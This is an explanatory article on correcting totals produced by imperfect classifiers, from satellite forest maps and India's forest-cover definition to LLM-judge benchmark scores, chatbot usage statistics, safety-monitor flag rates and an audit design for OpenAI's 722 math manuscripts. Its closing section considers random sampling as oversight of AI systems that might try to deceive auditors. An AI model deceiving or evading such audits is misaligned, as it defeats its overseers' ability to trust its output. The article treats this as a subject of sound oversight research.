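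The labelling rules have to cover units that contain more than one class. For example, a pixel might count as forest if trees cover more than 70% of it. An interpreter can lay a grid of points over a detailed photograph of the pixel and count how many fall on tree crowns. A dozen points are enough if the pixel is nearly all trees, but a pixel with 69% or 71% cover needs far more. In theoretical tests, adjusting the number of points to the difficulty of the pixel saved 50 to 75% of the labelling effort. Reviewers of chatbot conversations need similar rules, for example on whether a novelist's question about a character's suicide counts as self-harm.

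Many mapping teams have several interpreters label each unit separately and then discuss the units they disagree on. Interpreters may also record their confidence or a second-choice label. Tyukavina and colleagues warn against dropping low-confidence units and against using second choices to reduce disagreements with the map.

Finally, reviewers should work without knowing the machine's label, a practice called *blinding*. The CEOS protocol gives its highest rating for independence to assessments in which the interpreters are blinded, the sample is separate from the training data, and the organisation running the assessment did not make the map. It gives its lowest rating to assessments in which map-makers test their product on labels set aside from their own training sample.

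### What a 1% error rate does to the total

Suppose the reviewers in the million-unit example recognise every true positive but wrongly call 1% of the negatives positive. If they checked every unit, they would mislabel 9,900 of the 990,000 negatives and report 19,900 positives instead of 10,000. A sample estimates what the reviewers would have reported for the whole population, so the corrected total is also centred on 19,900. That is almost twice the true total and slightly further from it than the machine's uncorrected count of 18,900.

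Almost all the error comes from the unflagged stratum. In 770 unflagged checks, the reviewers find 0.8 missed positives on average and wrongly label nearly eight negatives as positive, each of which adds about 1,270 units to the estimated total. The 95% margin is only about ±7,300, so the interval usually excludes the true total. Ten times as many checks would narrow the margin to ±2,300 but leave the bias unchanged. To keep the bias below a tenth of the true total, the reviewers would have to misjudge no more than about one negative in a thousand.

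This calculation applies the rule for misclassification bias again, with the reviewers in place of the machine. The audit also counts the reviewers' false positives as cases that the machine missed, so its producer's accuracy appears to be 46% instead of 90%.

In *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, Foody (2010) measured such effects on twelve simulated data sets for which the truth was known. In one scenario, which Tyukavina and colleagues reproduce, a class covers 20% of the land, the map is 90% accurate and the reference labels are 95% accurate.

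| | True value | According to the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the class | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| User's accuracy | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| Producer's accuracy | 90.0% | 76.1% |

The map itself would show the class on 26% of the land, so these reference labels remove only half of its bias. Producer's accuracy was most distorted where little land had changed.

Errors in the reference labels distort the results much more for rare classes. In Foody (2024), *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, a class that covers 1% of the land appears to cover 14.7% when the reference labels are 86% accurate. If a map finds 85% of a class, its apparent producer's accuracy falls to 15% as the class becomes very rare. By then, nearly all the reference positives are reviewers' mistakes, and the map labels those as positive only at its false-positive rate.

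These simulations spread the reviewers' errors evenly over all the negatives. Real reviewers make most of their errors on borderline cases and seldom mistake a lake for a coffee plantation, so their false positive rate over a whole landscape is probably lower than their error rate on difficult units. It still has to be very low when the class covers only 1% of the landscape.

### How often interpreters disagree

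Nobody has a perfect set of labels to check reviewers against, so most studies measure how often reviewers agree with each other. Pengra and colleagues (2020), cited by Tyukavina and colleagues, found that interpreters of satellite images agreed on 88% of units overall. Agreement was 94% for water but only 46% for disturbed land, the class that matters most in a study of change. Foody cites a 2022 study of Antarctic ice shelves by Dell and colleagues, in which experts agreed on 78% of ponded water and 71% of slush.

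In a fragmented part of Amazonia, Powell and colleagues (2004) found 92.1% agreement among experts on primary forest and 48.8% on second-growth forest (forest regrown after clearing). Foody gives the study's average agreement as 86%, while the CEOS protocol says the experts disagreed on about 30% of cases. Both figures could be right if the first is an average over pairs of experts and the second counts every case where at least one expert disagreed.

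Agreement between interpreters is only a rough guide to their accuracy. If two interpreters are equally good and make their mistakes independently, 88% agreement means that each is right about 94% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, such as labelling young plantations as natural forest, they are less accurate than that, because they agree even where both are wrong.

### When reviewers share the machine's mistakes

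Reviewer errors that are independent of the machine's usually make the machine look less accurate than it is, because the audit counts them as machine errors. Correlated errors, which tend to fall on the same units the machine gets wrong, have the opposite effect. In Foody's 2010 simulations, a 10% error in the reference data lowered the measured producer's accuracy by 18.5% when the errors were independent and raised it by 12.3% when they were correlated.

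The same reversal appears in the million-unit example. The machine wrongly flags 9,900 negatives, exactly 1% of them, so the reviewers can make the same number of false positives in two very different ways.

| Reviewers' errors | Corrected total | User's accuracy | Producer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 47.6% | 90.0% |
| 1% of negatives, chosen independently of the machine | 19,900 | 48.1% | 45.7% |
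| 1% of negatives, the same ones the machine wrongly flagged | 19,900 | 100% | 95.0% |
| Half of all the machine's mistakes | 14,450 | 73.8% | 96.5% |

Reviewers' errors are easier to notice when they are independent of the machine's, because an auditor who finds that a trusted machine misses more than half of the positives will probably look again. If the reviewers repeat the machine's false positives, the machine appears almost flawless, so nobody has a reason to investigate, although the total is just as wrong.

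Reviewers can repeat the machine's mistakes if they see its label, follow the same faulty instructions as the people who labelled its training data, or rely on the same images as the machine. The charge of circular validation in the European harvest dispute was about relying on the same images. When the unit being checked is an AI's answer, persuasive wording might mislead both a human reviewer and an LLM judge.

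Shared errors can also determine which of several machines looks best. Tyukavina and colleagues describe an experiment by Radoux and Bogaert (2020) with simulated maps whose true overall accuracy ranged from 80% to 93%. For each map, Radoux and Bogaert made a set of reference labels in which half of the errors were correlated with that map's errors. Under every set, the map it was made for scored highest, even when another map was up to 13 percentage points more accurate.

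### Adjudication and second-stage checks

Having several people label each unit works very well against independent errors. If three reviewers each misjudge 1% of the negatives independently, at least two of them will be wrong about only three in every 10,000 negatives. A majority vote then reduces the corrected total in the example from 19,900 to about 10,300. But if a tenth of each reviewer's errors are on units that all three misjudge, the total is about 11,200, and if all their errors are shared, it stays at 19,900. McRoberts and colleagues (2018), whose results the CEOS protocol summarises, also found that a majority vote is more biased when there are fewer interpreters, or when they are less accurate or make more similar errors.

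*Adjudication* means settling disagreements between reviewers through discussion or a senior reviewer. It costs less than collecting a third label for every unit and gives more thought to the difficult cases. However, it cannot catch mistakes that the first reviewers share, because units on which they agree are not reviewed again.

In a more expensive second-stage check, an expert with better evidence rechecks a random subsample of the reviewers' work, just as the reviewers checked a sample of the machine's. This method does not require the errors to be independent, only that the subsample is random and the expert is right.

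In the example, the reviewers call about 120 of the 1,000 sampled units positive. If an expert rechecks all 120, this removes every false positive and the estimate is again centred on 10,000. To learn whether the reviewers also miss positives, the expert has to recheck some of the units they called negative. If the expert rechecks 100 of the roughly 760 such units in the unflagged stratum, each represents about 9,700 units, so overturning a single label would nearly double the estimated total. Rare cases in a large stratum are therefore a problem at the second stage too.

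Radoux and Bogaert found that 100 labels with 99% accuracy gave a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 labels with 95% accuracy. This supports the CEOS advice to put quality before quantity, but the comparison covers only overall accuracy. Neither sample would give a reliable estimate of the total for a class that makes up 1% of the units. If the error rate is the same for units inside and outside the class, the larger sample would give an estimate of about 5.9%, and the smaller one would contain only one true positive on average.

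An auditor who knows the reviewers' error rates can put them into the Rogan-Gladen formula in place of the machine's. With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99%, an apparent share of 1.99% becomes (0.0199 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or 1%. As with the machine's rates, a small error in the assumed specificity would cause a large error in the total.

### Latent class models

Latent class models do not need a trusted label. They treat the true class as a hidden variable and infer it, together with each labeller's error rates, from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect labellers. Hui and Walter published the best-known version in 1980, for medical tests.

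In their design, two labellers, such as the machine and a reviewer, label the same units in two populations with different shares of positives. The six unknowns are the share of positives in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each labeller. Crossing the two labels gives a table with four cells for each population. The four shares in a table must add up to one, so each table gives three independent numbers, and the two tables together give just enough to solve for the six unknowns. A single population would give three numbers for five unknowns and so no unique solution, although adding a third labeller would give enough numbers for one.

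The calculation assumes that each labeller has the same error rates in both populations and that the labellers' errors are independent given the truth. Among truly negative units, for example, a false positive from the machine must not make a false positive from the reviewer more likely.

If the second assumption fails, the model can treat shared errors as correct labels. For example, if the reviewers repeat every one of the machine's mistakes, the two agree on all the units, so the model estimates that both are error-free and that there are 18,900 positives. The data can't reveal this failure, because the model uses all six numbers to estimate six unknowns, which leaves none to test the assumption.

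Foody's 2010 study used a latent class model to estimate both accuracy and the extent of change without reference data, provided the analyst specifies the model appropriately. Foody later suggested running several classifiers on the same images to provide the labels. Such classifiers are unlikely to make independent mistakes, since a cloud or a mixed pixel affects all of them. Foody noted that some versions of the model allow correlated errors, but those versions have more unknowns and so need more labellers or outside information. Latent class models are therefore most useful when the labels come from different kinds of evidence, such as a satellite image and a field visit. A trusted second-stage check rests on safer assumptions, if the auditor can afford one.

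### India's forest cover

Even perfect labels can produce a misleading total if readers have a different class in mind from the one the reviewers counted. India's official forest area is an example. The Forest Survey of India, a government agency, has published an assessment about every two years since 1987. The latest, *India State of Forest Report 2023*, came out in December 2024 and puts the country's forest cover at 715,343 square kilometres, or nearly 22% of its land.

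*Indian State of Forest Report (ISFR) 2023* (2025), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, defines forest cover as any land of at least one hectare where tree canopy covers at least 10% of the ground, regardless of ownership or legal status. This definition includes orchards, bamboo and palms. An earlier answer from the ministry also lists tea gardens and rubber and coffee plantations.

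Tree cover, a separate category of smaller patches and scattered trees, adds 112,014 square kilometres. The government often quotes the sum of the two, 25.17% of the country. It did so again at a United Nations forestry meeting in Rome in September 2026, according to IANS's *India showcases forest and landscape restoration initiatives at COFO 28* (2026).

Sharachchandra Lele, an environmental researcher in Bangalore, objects in *India's forest surveys conceal a deep institutional failure* (2025) that the forest figure merges natural forest with plantations. Lele gives the example of Kodagu, a coffee-growing district in the south, where the Forest Survey has reported forest cover of 78–81% for 20 years. Official land statistics put more than 25% of the district under coffee and another 36% under other agriculture, which leaves less than 40% for forest. The recorded coffee would explain only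 part of this gap of about 40 points. The rest may be unrecorded coffee growing, which Lele mentions, or other farmland with enough trees to meet the definition.

Lele also cites older maps by the Karnataka forest department, in which plantations made up 10% of the forest cover in the heavily forested Uttara Kannada district and a much larger share in the dry eastern plains. These local figures cannot be scaled up to the whole country because Kodagu has an unusually large amount of coffee.

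Critics sometimes use a national figure of 194,977 square kilometres for forest cover outside officially recorded forest areas, which the policy institute RGICS takes from the 2023 report. That is 27% of all forest cover, but it is a poor measure of plantations. Natural forest also grows on private and community land, and forest departments have planted teak and eucalyptus inside recorded forests.

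The ministry replies that its definition conforms to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The protocol's rules let a country set minimum canopy cover between 10% and 30%, minimum area between 0.05 and 1 hectare, and minimum potential tree height between 2 and 5 metres. India's thresholds are within those ranges, with canopy cover at the lowest value allowed. But these thresholds do not determine whether an orchard counts as a forest. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, to which India reports the same figures, excludes fruit orchards and oil palm plantations from its definition. India's Forest Conservation Act of 1980 also treats coffee, tea and rubber as non-forest uses, as Lele points out.

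Environment minister Bhupender Yadav answered similar criticism of the previous report by saying that plantations also play a crucial ecological role, according to The Wire Science's *No Plantations Can Replace Natural Forests, Despite What the Minister Said*. Lele partly agrees, since coffee grown under shade trees supports some wildlife and protects soil and water. But Lele objects to using a single number, because it hides the differences and because readers who care about wildlife, timber or grazing need different totals.

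A member of parliament asked about a group of retired civil servants who had called the 2023 report misleading. The ministry replied in *Indian State of Forest Report, 2023* (2025) that it had received no formal letter from them and that the Forest Survey had sent rejoinders to two news outlets. The same day, another member, who followed the subject, asked whether mango plantations contributed 13.25% of the increase in forest cover. The ministry explained that 13.25% was mango's share of the wood volume in trees outside recorded forests, so the member had applied a correct figure for wood volume to forest area.

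The definition affects the trend as well. The Wire reports that forest cover grew by 156 square kilometres between the 2021 and 2023 reports, 149 of them outside recorded forest areas. A country can lose natural forest while its forest cover rises, if plantations expand faster. The increase is only 0.02% of the total, so a tiny change in the map's error rates between the two reports could create or erase it.

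No amount of sampling under the official definition could settle this dispute, because reviewers who followed it would label a coffee plantation as forest and auditors would confirm the official figure. Auditors can instead ask reviewers to record the kind of trees they see, then calculate a total for each definition from the same sample. If plantations and orchards made up a fifth of India's official forest cover, auditors could use 1,000 random points within it to estimate their area to within about 18,000 square kilometres, or 2.5% of the forest cover.

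Reviewers of such a sample would need to tell shaded coffee from natural forest. The Forest Survey once told Lele that it merged the two because it could not separate them reliably on its images. Lele answers that the agency's maps from the 1990s showed coffee separately and that newer methods make the distinction easier. Separating the two on a map of the whole country may still be hard, but a field team could visit the doubtful points in a sample of 1,000.

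## Applying the methods to totals produced by language models

A language model that labels a million conversations does the same job as a classifier that labels a million pixels, and auditors can correct its totals in the same way. The parts of the two audits correspond as follows.

| Part of the audit | Satellite map | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Pixel | Conversation, answer or manuscript |
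| Machine label | Class on the map | Label from an LLM judge |
| Reference label | Field visit or sharper photograph | Expert review under written rules |
| List of units | All pixels in the country | Log of conversations or list of graded answers |
| Cause of drift | New satellite or program | New judge model or prompt, or a change in users |

On many tests of AI models, about half of the answers are good, so false positives do not outnumber true positives as they do for a rare class. But LLM judges can be far less accurate than a good map. *Youden's J*, a common summary of a judge's quality, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. The machine in the million-unit example has a J of 0.89, while in the experiments below J is mostly between 0.1 and 0.7.

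### Benchmark scores from LLM judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. When the answers are free text, developers often ask an LLM judge to mark each one right or wrong, or to pick the better of two. They then report the share of favourable verdicts, which is a counting estimate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a judge that accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. With this judge, a model that answers 30% of the questions correctly would score 48%, and one that answers 90% correctly would score 84%, which reduces the gap between them from 60 points to 36. The judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out only when the model's true accuracy is 75%.

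Lee and colleagues gave the simulated judge 1,000 answers to grade and used 200 more with human labels to measure its error rates. They repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the level where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

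They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The true value is a model's win rate, the share of votes it receives. For six models, they had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers, measured its error rates on a random 10% of the pairs, and estimated the win rate on the rest. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias closer to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of cases. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate two models of similar quality.

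Chen and colleagues compared several corrections on newer Chatbot Arena votes. They used three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414 to 494 votes, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 trials, they kept a random 10% of the votes and hid the rest. The table shows how the corrections' 90% intervals performed.

| Method | Intervals that contained the true win rate | Average width, percentage points |
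|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | from 0% to nearly 100% | not compared |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | about 90% | 27–30 |

The raw score did well only where a judge's errors happened to balance. It failed completely for Claude against Qwen3-235B, where people preferred Claude's answer 45.1% of the time. At the error rates Chen and colleagues measured, Claude would win about 62% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini and about 56% of those judged by GPT-5.2, so both raw scores would put the wrong model ahead. Those error rates are rough, since they come from only about 49 votes, but the trials confirm that the bias was large.

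The newer judge, GPT-5.2, was not clearly better than GPT-4o-mini at predicting human votes. Its J was higher in one pairing, lower in another and the same in the third. With so few votes, each J has a standard error of about 0.14, so these comparisons are weak evidence of which judge is better.

### When the judge saves no human work

Chen and colleagues kept 41 to 49 votes. By the ordinary formula, that many votes would give 90% intervals about 24 to 26 points wide without any judge. Even the best correction gave slightly wider intervals, so these judges seem to have saved no human labelling.

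Lee and colleagues reached a similar result by asking when a corrected judge score varies less than an estimate that uses the same number of human labels directly on the answers being evaluated. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4% for the judge to help, and at that level it helps only when about half of the answers are correct. At 90%, it helps when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini already met it.

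This threshold applies to the Rogan-Gladen correction, which performs poorly with weak judges. If a judge with a J of 0.4 and equal error rates grades a model that is right half the time, the Rogan-Gladen correction would need about five times as many human labels as an estimate without a judge. The tuned correction would need 16% fewer labels than the estimate without a judge, provided the judge grades a very large number of answers.

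Grouping the answers better can further reduce the number of checks needed. In simulations of machine-scored texts in 810 settings, Mozer and colleagues found that stratifying did almost no harm even when the machine's errors did not differ between groups. An auditor of a benchmark could therefore group the answers by subject or length without much risk. Giving more checks to the groups with the most variable errors helped further, but they assumed that the auditor knew this variability in advance, so real gains would be smaller.

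### One calibration set for several models

A *calibration set* is a collection of units with both human and judge labels, which an analyst uses to measure the judge's errors. Human labels are expensive, so a developer who releases a new model every month would like to reuse the same set.

Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen partly because it allows some reuse of a calibration set. Suppose 25% of the calibration answers are correct, while 50% of the new model's answers are correct. The simulated judge described earlier accepts 45% of the calibration answers, which is 20 points too many. It accepts 60% of the new answers, and subtracting 20 points gives 40%, which is too low. Rogan-Gladen gives exactly 50%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

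That advantage depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on every model's answers. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, but the second writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge rejects 70% of the first model's wrong answers and only 60% of the second's. The raw scores are 66% and 70%. If the analyst corrects both with the first model's error rates, the results are 60% and 66.7%. The correction divides any such false lead by J, which here increases it from four points to almost seven. The increase is larger for weaker judges because their J is smaller.

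*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure with real models. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
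|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate sets | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate sets | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. Gemma also trailed in the raw scores, though by much less. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so its labels on Gemma's answers were nearly useless. The pattern was the same with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

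In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. When the judge is weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled answers, so a calibration set that happened to favour Gemma could explain the overestimate.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set, and not sharing it if the values clearly differ. The mathematics results show that this check is too weak on its own. The difference in J there was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02, so the models passed the check, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the two were practically tied. The check also needs human labels for every model, which cancels part of the labelling saved by sharing. A similar mistake affected the South American tree crop map, whose makers applied a correction factor from four countries to the rest of the continent.

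### Bounds on the judge's errors

An auditor may know a judge's error rates only roughly. In the million-unit example, suppose the auditor knows only that sensitivity is between 85% and 95% and specificity is between 98.8% and 99.2%. The machine's count of 18,900 then implies a true total between about 7,400 and 12,900. This calculation needs no human labels, but the range is only as reliable as the bounds on sensitivity and specificity.

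*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines bounds on the judges' error rates with human labels. The method searches for the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit all the labels, considering only error rates inside the bounds. This stops a small, unlucky sample from pulling the estimate towards implausible values. The bounds could come from earlier experience, but in the experiments they come from the same human labels, as intervals with a 75% probability of containing each error rate.

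One experiment estimated how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments, with a Llama model as the judge. Another estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers. In both, the bounds reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that don't use strata. Stratifying by the judge's confidence and setting separate bounds in each stratum reduced this error by up to 23% in the first experiment and more than 30% in the second, compared with the strongest alternative.

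A reduction of 9% helps about as much as 10% more human labels, so the bounds alone help only modestly. They also introduce a small bias. Shen and colleagues prove that if fixed error rates are slightly wrong, the bias remains however many labels the auditor collects. For a class that makes up 1% of the units, a one-point mistake in the false positive rate causes 99 times as much bias as a one-point mistake in sensitivity. An auditor who borrows bounds from earlier work should therefore be most careful about the false positive rate. The proof does not cover bounds that come from the same labels as the estimate, for which the evidence is only experimental.

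### Usage statistics from private conversations

AI companies publish figures on what people use chatbots for. The figures come from a classifier that labels each conversation as, for example, writing help or health advice. Privacy makes these figures harder to audit than benchmarks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes running automated classifiers, without human review, on conversations from heavy users and a random control group.

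A comparison between two such groups can be misleading even if the classifier has the same error rates for both. Suppose 3% of heavy users' conversations and 1% of other users' are truly emotional, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 3.67% and 1.89% of them, so a threefold difference looks less than twofold. If the classifier has a higher false positive rate for heavy users, perhaps because their conversations are longer, the difference may look too large.

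The study used another classifier to keep only English conversations, so any English conversation that this classifier mislabelled was left out of the results. An audit that samples only from the filtered conversations cannot detect these omissions.

Researchers can read conversations that users choose to donate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It applies OpenAI's published list of 24 topics, with OpenAI's definitions and prompt, so that the results can be compared with the company's figures. People labelled some of the conversations to validate each classifier. A fixed list can hide local uses, so the study also uses a method that finds topics without a list.

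Human validation of this kind is valuable, but donated conversations are not a probability sample of all conversations. People may withhold the ones about illness, debt or sex. An analyst who uses the measured error rates to correct a company's totals assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on the conversations people withhold. The company faces the same problem if it validates its classifier on public or invented conversations to avoid reading private ones.

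Readers can also learn little about individual topics from a single accuracy figure. Suppose a classifier with 24 topics labels 85% of the conversations in each topic correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 23. A topic that makes up 30% of conversations will appear to make up 26%, while one that makes up 1% will appear to make up 1.5%, an overcount of 50%. Rare topics are also the hardest to validate, because if reviewers label 500 random conversations, only about five will belong to a 1% topic.

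A total also depends on the unit being counted. *How People Use ChatGPT* also sorts conversations by intent, such as asking for information or getting a task done. It labels each user message, with the previous five turns as context, and gives the conversation its most common label. This rule is clear, but it would give a total of zero for an intent that appears in a tenth of the messages of every conversation. The right rule depends on the question. In a count of conversations that involve self-harm, one message in forty should probably be enough to include a conversation.

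Privacy does not rule out a proper audit, because reviewers need to read only a small number of conversations. The stratified design for the million-unit example needed 1,660 checks, about one conversation in 600, to reach a standard error of 1,000. A company could ask the users in those conversations for permission. For a rare class, however, even a few refusals would leave the total very uncertain, as would any other units that reviewers cannot check.

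### From a monitor's flags to a rate

Developers also run monitors, classifiers that look for misuse or for bad behaviour by the model itself. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, might give the share of conversations that a monitor flagged. If it also gives the monitor's precision and recall, a reader can correct the rate:

**corrected rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall**

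Multiplying by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by recall adds the cases the monitor missed. In the million-unit example, 1.89% × 47.6% ÷ 90% gives 1%, the true rate.

The formula is exact only if all three numbers describe the same conversations, the same version of the monitor and the same threshold. Precision is the easiest to get wrong. The monitor in the example has a precision of 98.9% on a test set where half the cases are positive. With that figure, the formula gives about 20,800 cases, which is further from the true 10,000 than the uncorrected count of 18,900. The developer can avoid this error by having people check a random sample of the flags from real use.

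Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing what the monitor missed. A developer may test the monitor on known examples, such as attacks written by its own staff, but real cases are often less obvious. Suppose the monitor finds 90% of the staff's examples but only 60% of the real cases, and 9,000 of the cases it flagged are genuine. Using the 90% figure, the developer would estimate a total of 10,000 real cases, when the actual total is 15,000.

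Measuring recall on a test set can also make the total look too certain. Suppose reviewers check 500 flagged conversations and the developer measures recall on 100 known positives. The usual formulas give a margin of about ±1,100 around a total of 10,000, compared with about ±2,500 for a stratified audit with 1,000 checks. The first margin is narrower because it leaves out the chance that the test examples differ from real cases, which a random sample of unflagged conversations accounts for.

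### Auditing 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

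These manuscripts took much less effort to produce than they take to check. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI put the computing for each result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use and cautioned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

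About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check shows whether the code proves its formal statement, but a reader still has to compare that statement with the manuscript's claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for this release.

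The Xena author counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post quoted on the social network Mathstodon (theHigherGeometer, 2026). OpenAI had never said that the code stated the main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

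OpenAI's December 2026 work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture shows the same difference in scope. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many.

Auditors of the October release first have to choose what to sample. They can sample the 722 manuscripts to estimate how many papers are sound, or the 372 problems to estimate how many the model solved or advanced. If they sample problems, reviewers would read all the manuscripts on each one together. To estimate the model's success rate, auditors also need to count the problems on which it failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports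 that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 problems would represent a success rate of about 9% if every posted result were sound.

Suppose the auditor wants to know how many manuscripts prove their main claim. About 325 have Lean code and 397 do not. The auditor would start with all 325, because comparing two statements takes much less time than refereeing a proof. For each one, a computer rebuilds the code, confirms that no step is missing and lists the axioms the proof uses. A specialist then checks three things:

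- whether the definitions in the code have their usual mathematical meaning;
- whether the formal theorem is the paper's main theorem, without extra conditions;
- whether that theorem answers the problem as mathematicians originally posed it.

If the code falls short of the main theorem at the same rate as in the count, 38 in 290, about 43 manuscripts move to the stratum that needs ordinary refereeing. That stratum then has 437 manuscripts, excluding the three withdrawn papers, which already count as unsound. The table illustrates the design with invented results.

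| Stratum | Manuscripts | What reviewers check | Sample | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of the main claim | 282 | A second specialist repeats the comparison of statements | 60 | 60 match |
| No Lean proof of the main claim | 437 | An expert in the field referees the whole argument | 100 | 85 sound |
| Withdrawn | 3 | Nothing further | – | 0 sound |

The refereed stratum contributes 85% of 437, or about 371 manuscripts. Adding the 282 with a matching Lean proof gives an estimate of 653.

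The margin is narrower than the usual formula gives because the referees read almost a quarter of the stratum, leaving only 337 manuscripts uncertain. The auditor allows for this by multiplying the variance by the unread share, 337 ÷ 437. The standard error is then about 14 manuscripts, and the 95% interval is 653 ± 27, or 626 to 680. With 50 referee reports the margin would be ±41, and with 200 it would be ±16.

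That interval assumes that the first specialist judged all 282 formal statements correctly. Repeating 60 of the comparisons revealed no mistakes, but at 95% confidence there could still be up to 12 in the whole stratum. A cautious auditor would therefore reduce the interval's lower limit from 626 to 614.

The auditor also needs rules for two other cases. A manuscript that relies on a result from another manuscript, as two of the withdrawn papers did, should count as sound only if that result holds too, so the referee has to check every earlier result it depends on. Some referees may also be unable to decide. If ten of the 100 reports are inconclusive, they represent about 44 manuscripts, which is more than the sampling margin. The auditor should then report the total twice, once counting all the undecided papers as sound and once counting them all as unsound.

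### What a published AI total should report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a total, with the audit from the million-unit example as an illustration.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| List of units | All 1,000,000 conversations in March, except deleted ones |
| Labelling rules | A conversation counts if at least one message mentions the user's own self-harm; full rules published |
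| Model version | Name and version of the chatbot and of the judge, with the judge's prompt and threshold |
| Sample design | Random draw of 230 flagged and 770 unflagged conversations; none unread |
| Error matrix | Flagged: about 9,000 positive and 9,900 negative. Unflagged: about 1,300 positive and 979,800 negative |
| Total and interval | 18,900 flagged; corrected total 10,300 ± 2,800 |

The error matrix should give estimated numbers for the whole population, with the raw sample counts beside them. Readers can then see that the estimate of 1,300 missed cases comes from a single sampled conversation. Publishing the raw and corrected totals lets them check the calculation. The versions matter because a new judge can change the count even when nothing else has changed.

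Fiedler's checklist for LLM judges adds a few items. A report should state which sources of random error its interval covers, since an interval may account for the choice of questions but not for the small number of human labels. It should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals. A report that compares models should state whether they shared a calibration set and how much the judge's J differed between them.

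Fiedler also advises making a weaker claim when the judge is poor, instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most welcome answer. On the biology questions, five methods put Gemma's lead anywhere from −33 to +15 points, so a sound report would have said that this judge could not be used to determine which model was better.

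## Does the argument from sampling to AI oversight hold?

A random sample measures errors in the same way whatever causes them. This suggests an argument for how to oversee AI systems whose output nobody can read in full. It has five premises:

1. The system's output divides into a fixed list of units.
2. The auditor draws units at random after the output is fixed.
3. A reviewer can judge a sampled unit correctly, at a higher cost.
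4. What matters is a total or an average over the units.
5. The audited system is the one in use.

If all five are true, a modest sample bounds the error in the whole output, even if the system tried to deceive the auditor. For example, an auditor who checks 1,000 random units and finds no errors can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the units are wrong.

The premises are nearly true for a count of last month's conversations, but any of them can fail in more ambitious work. Researchers have proposed several fixes, and each adds a new assumption.

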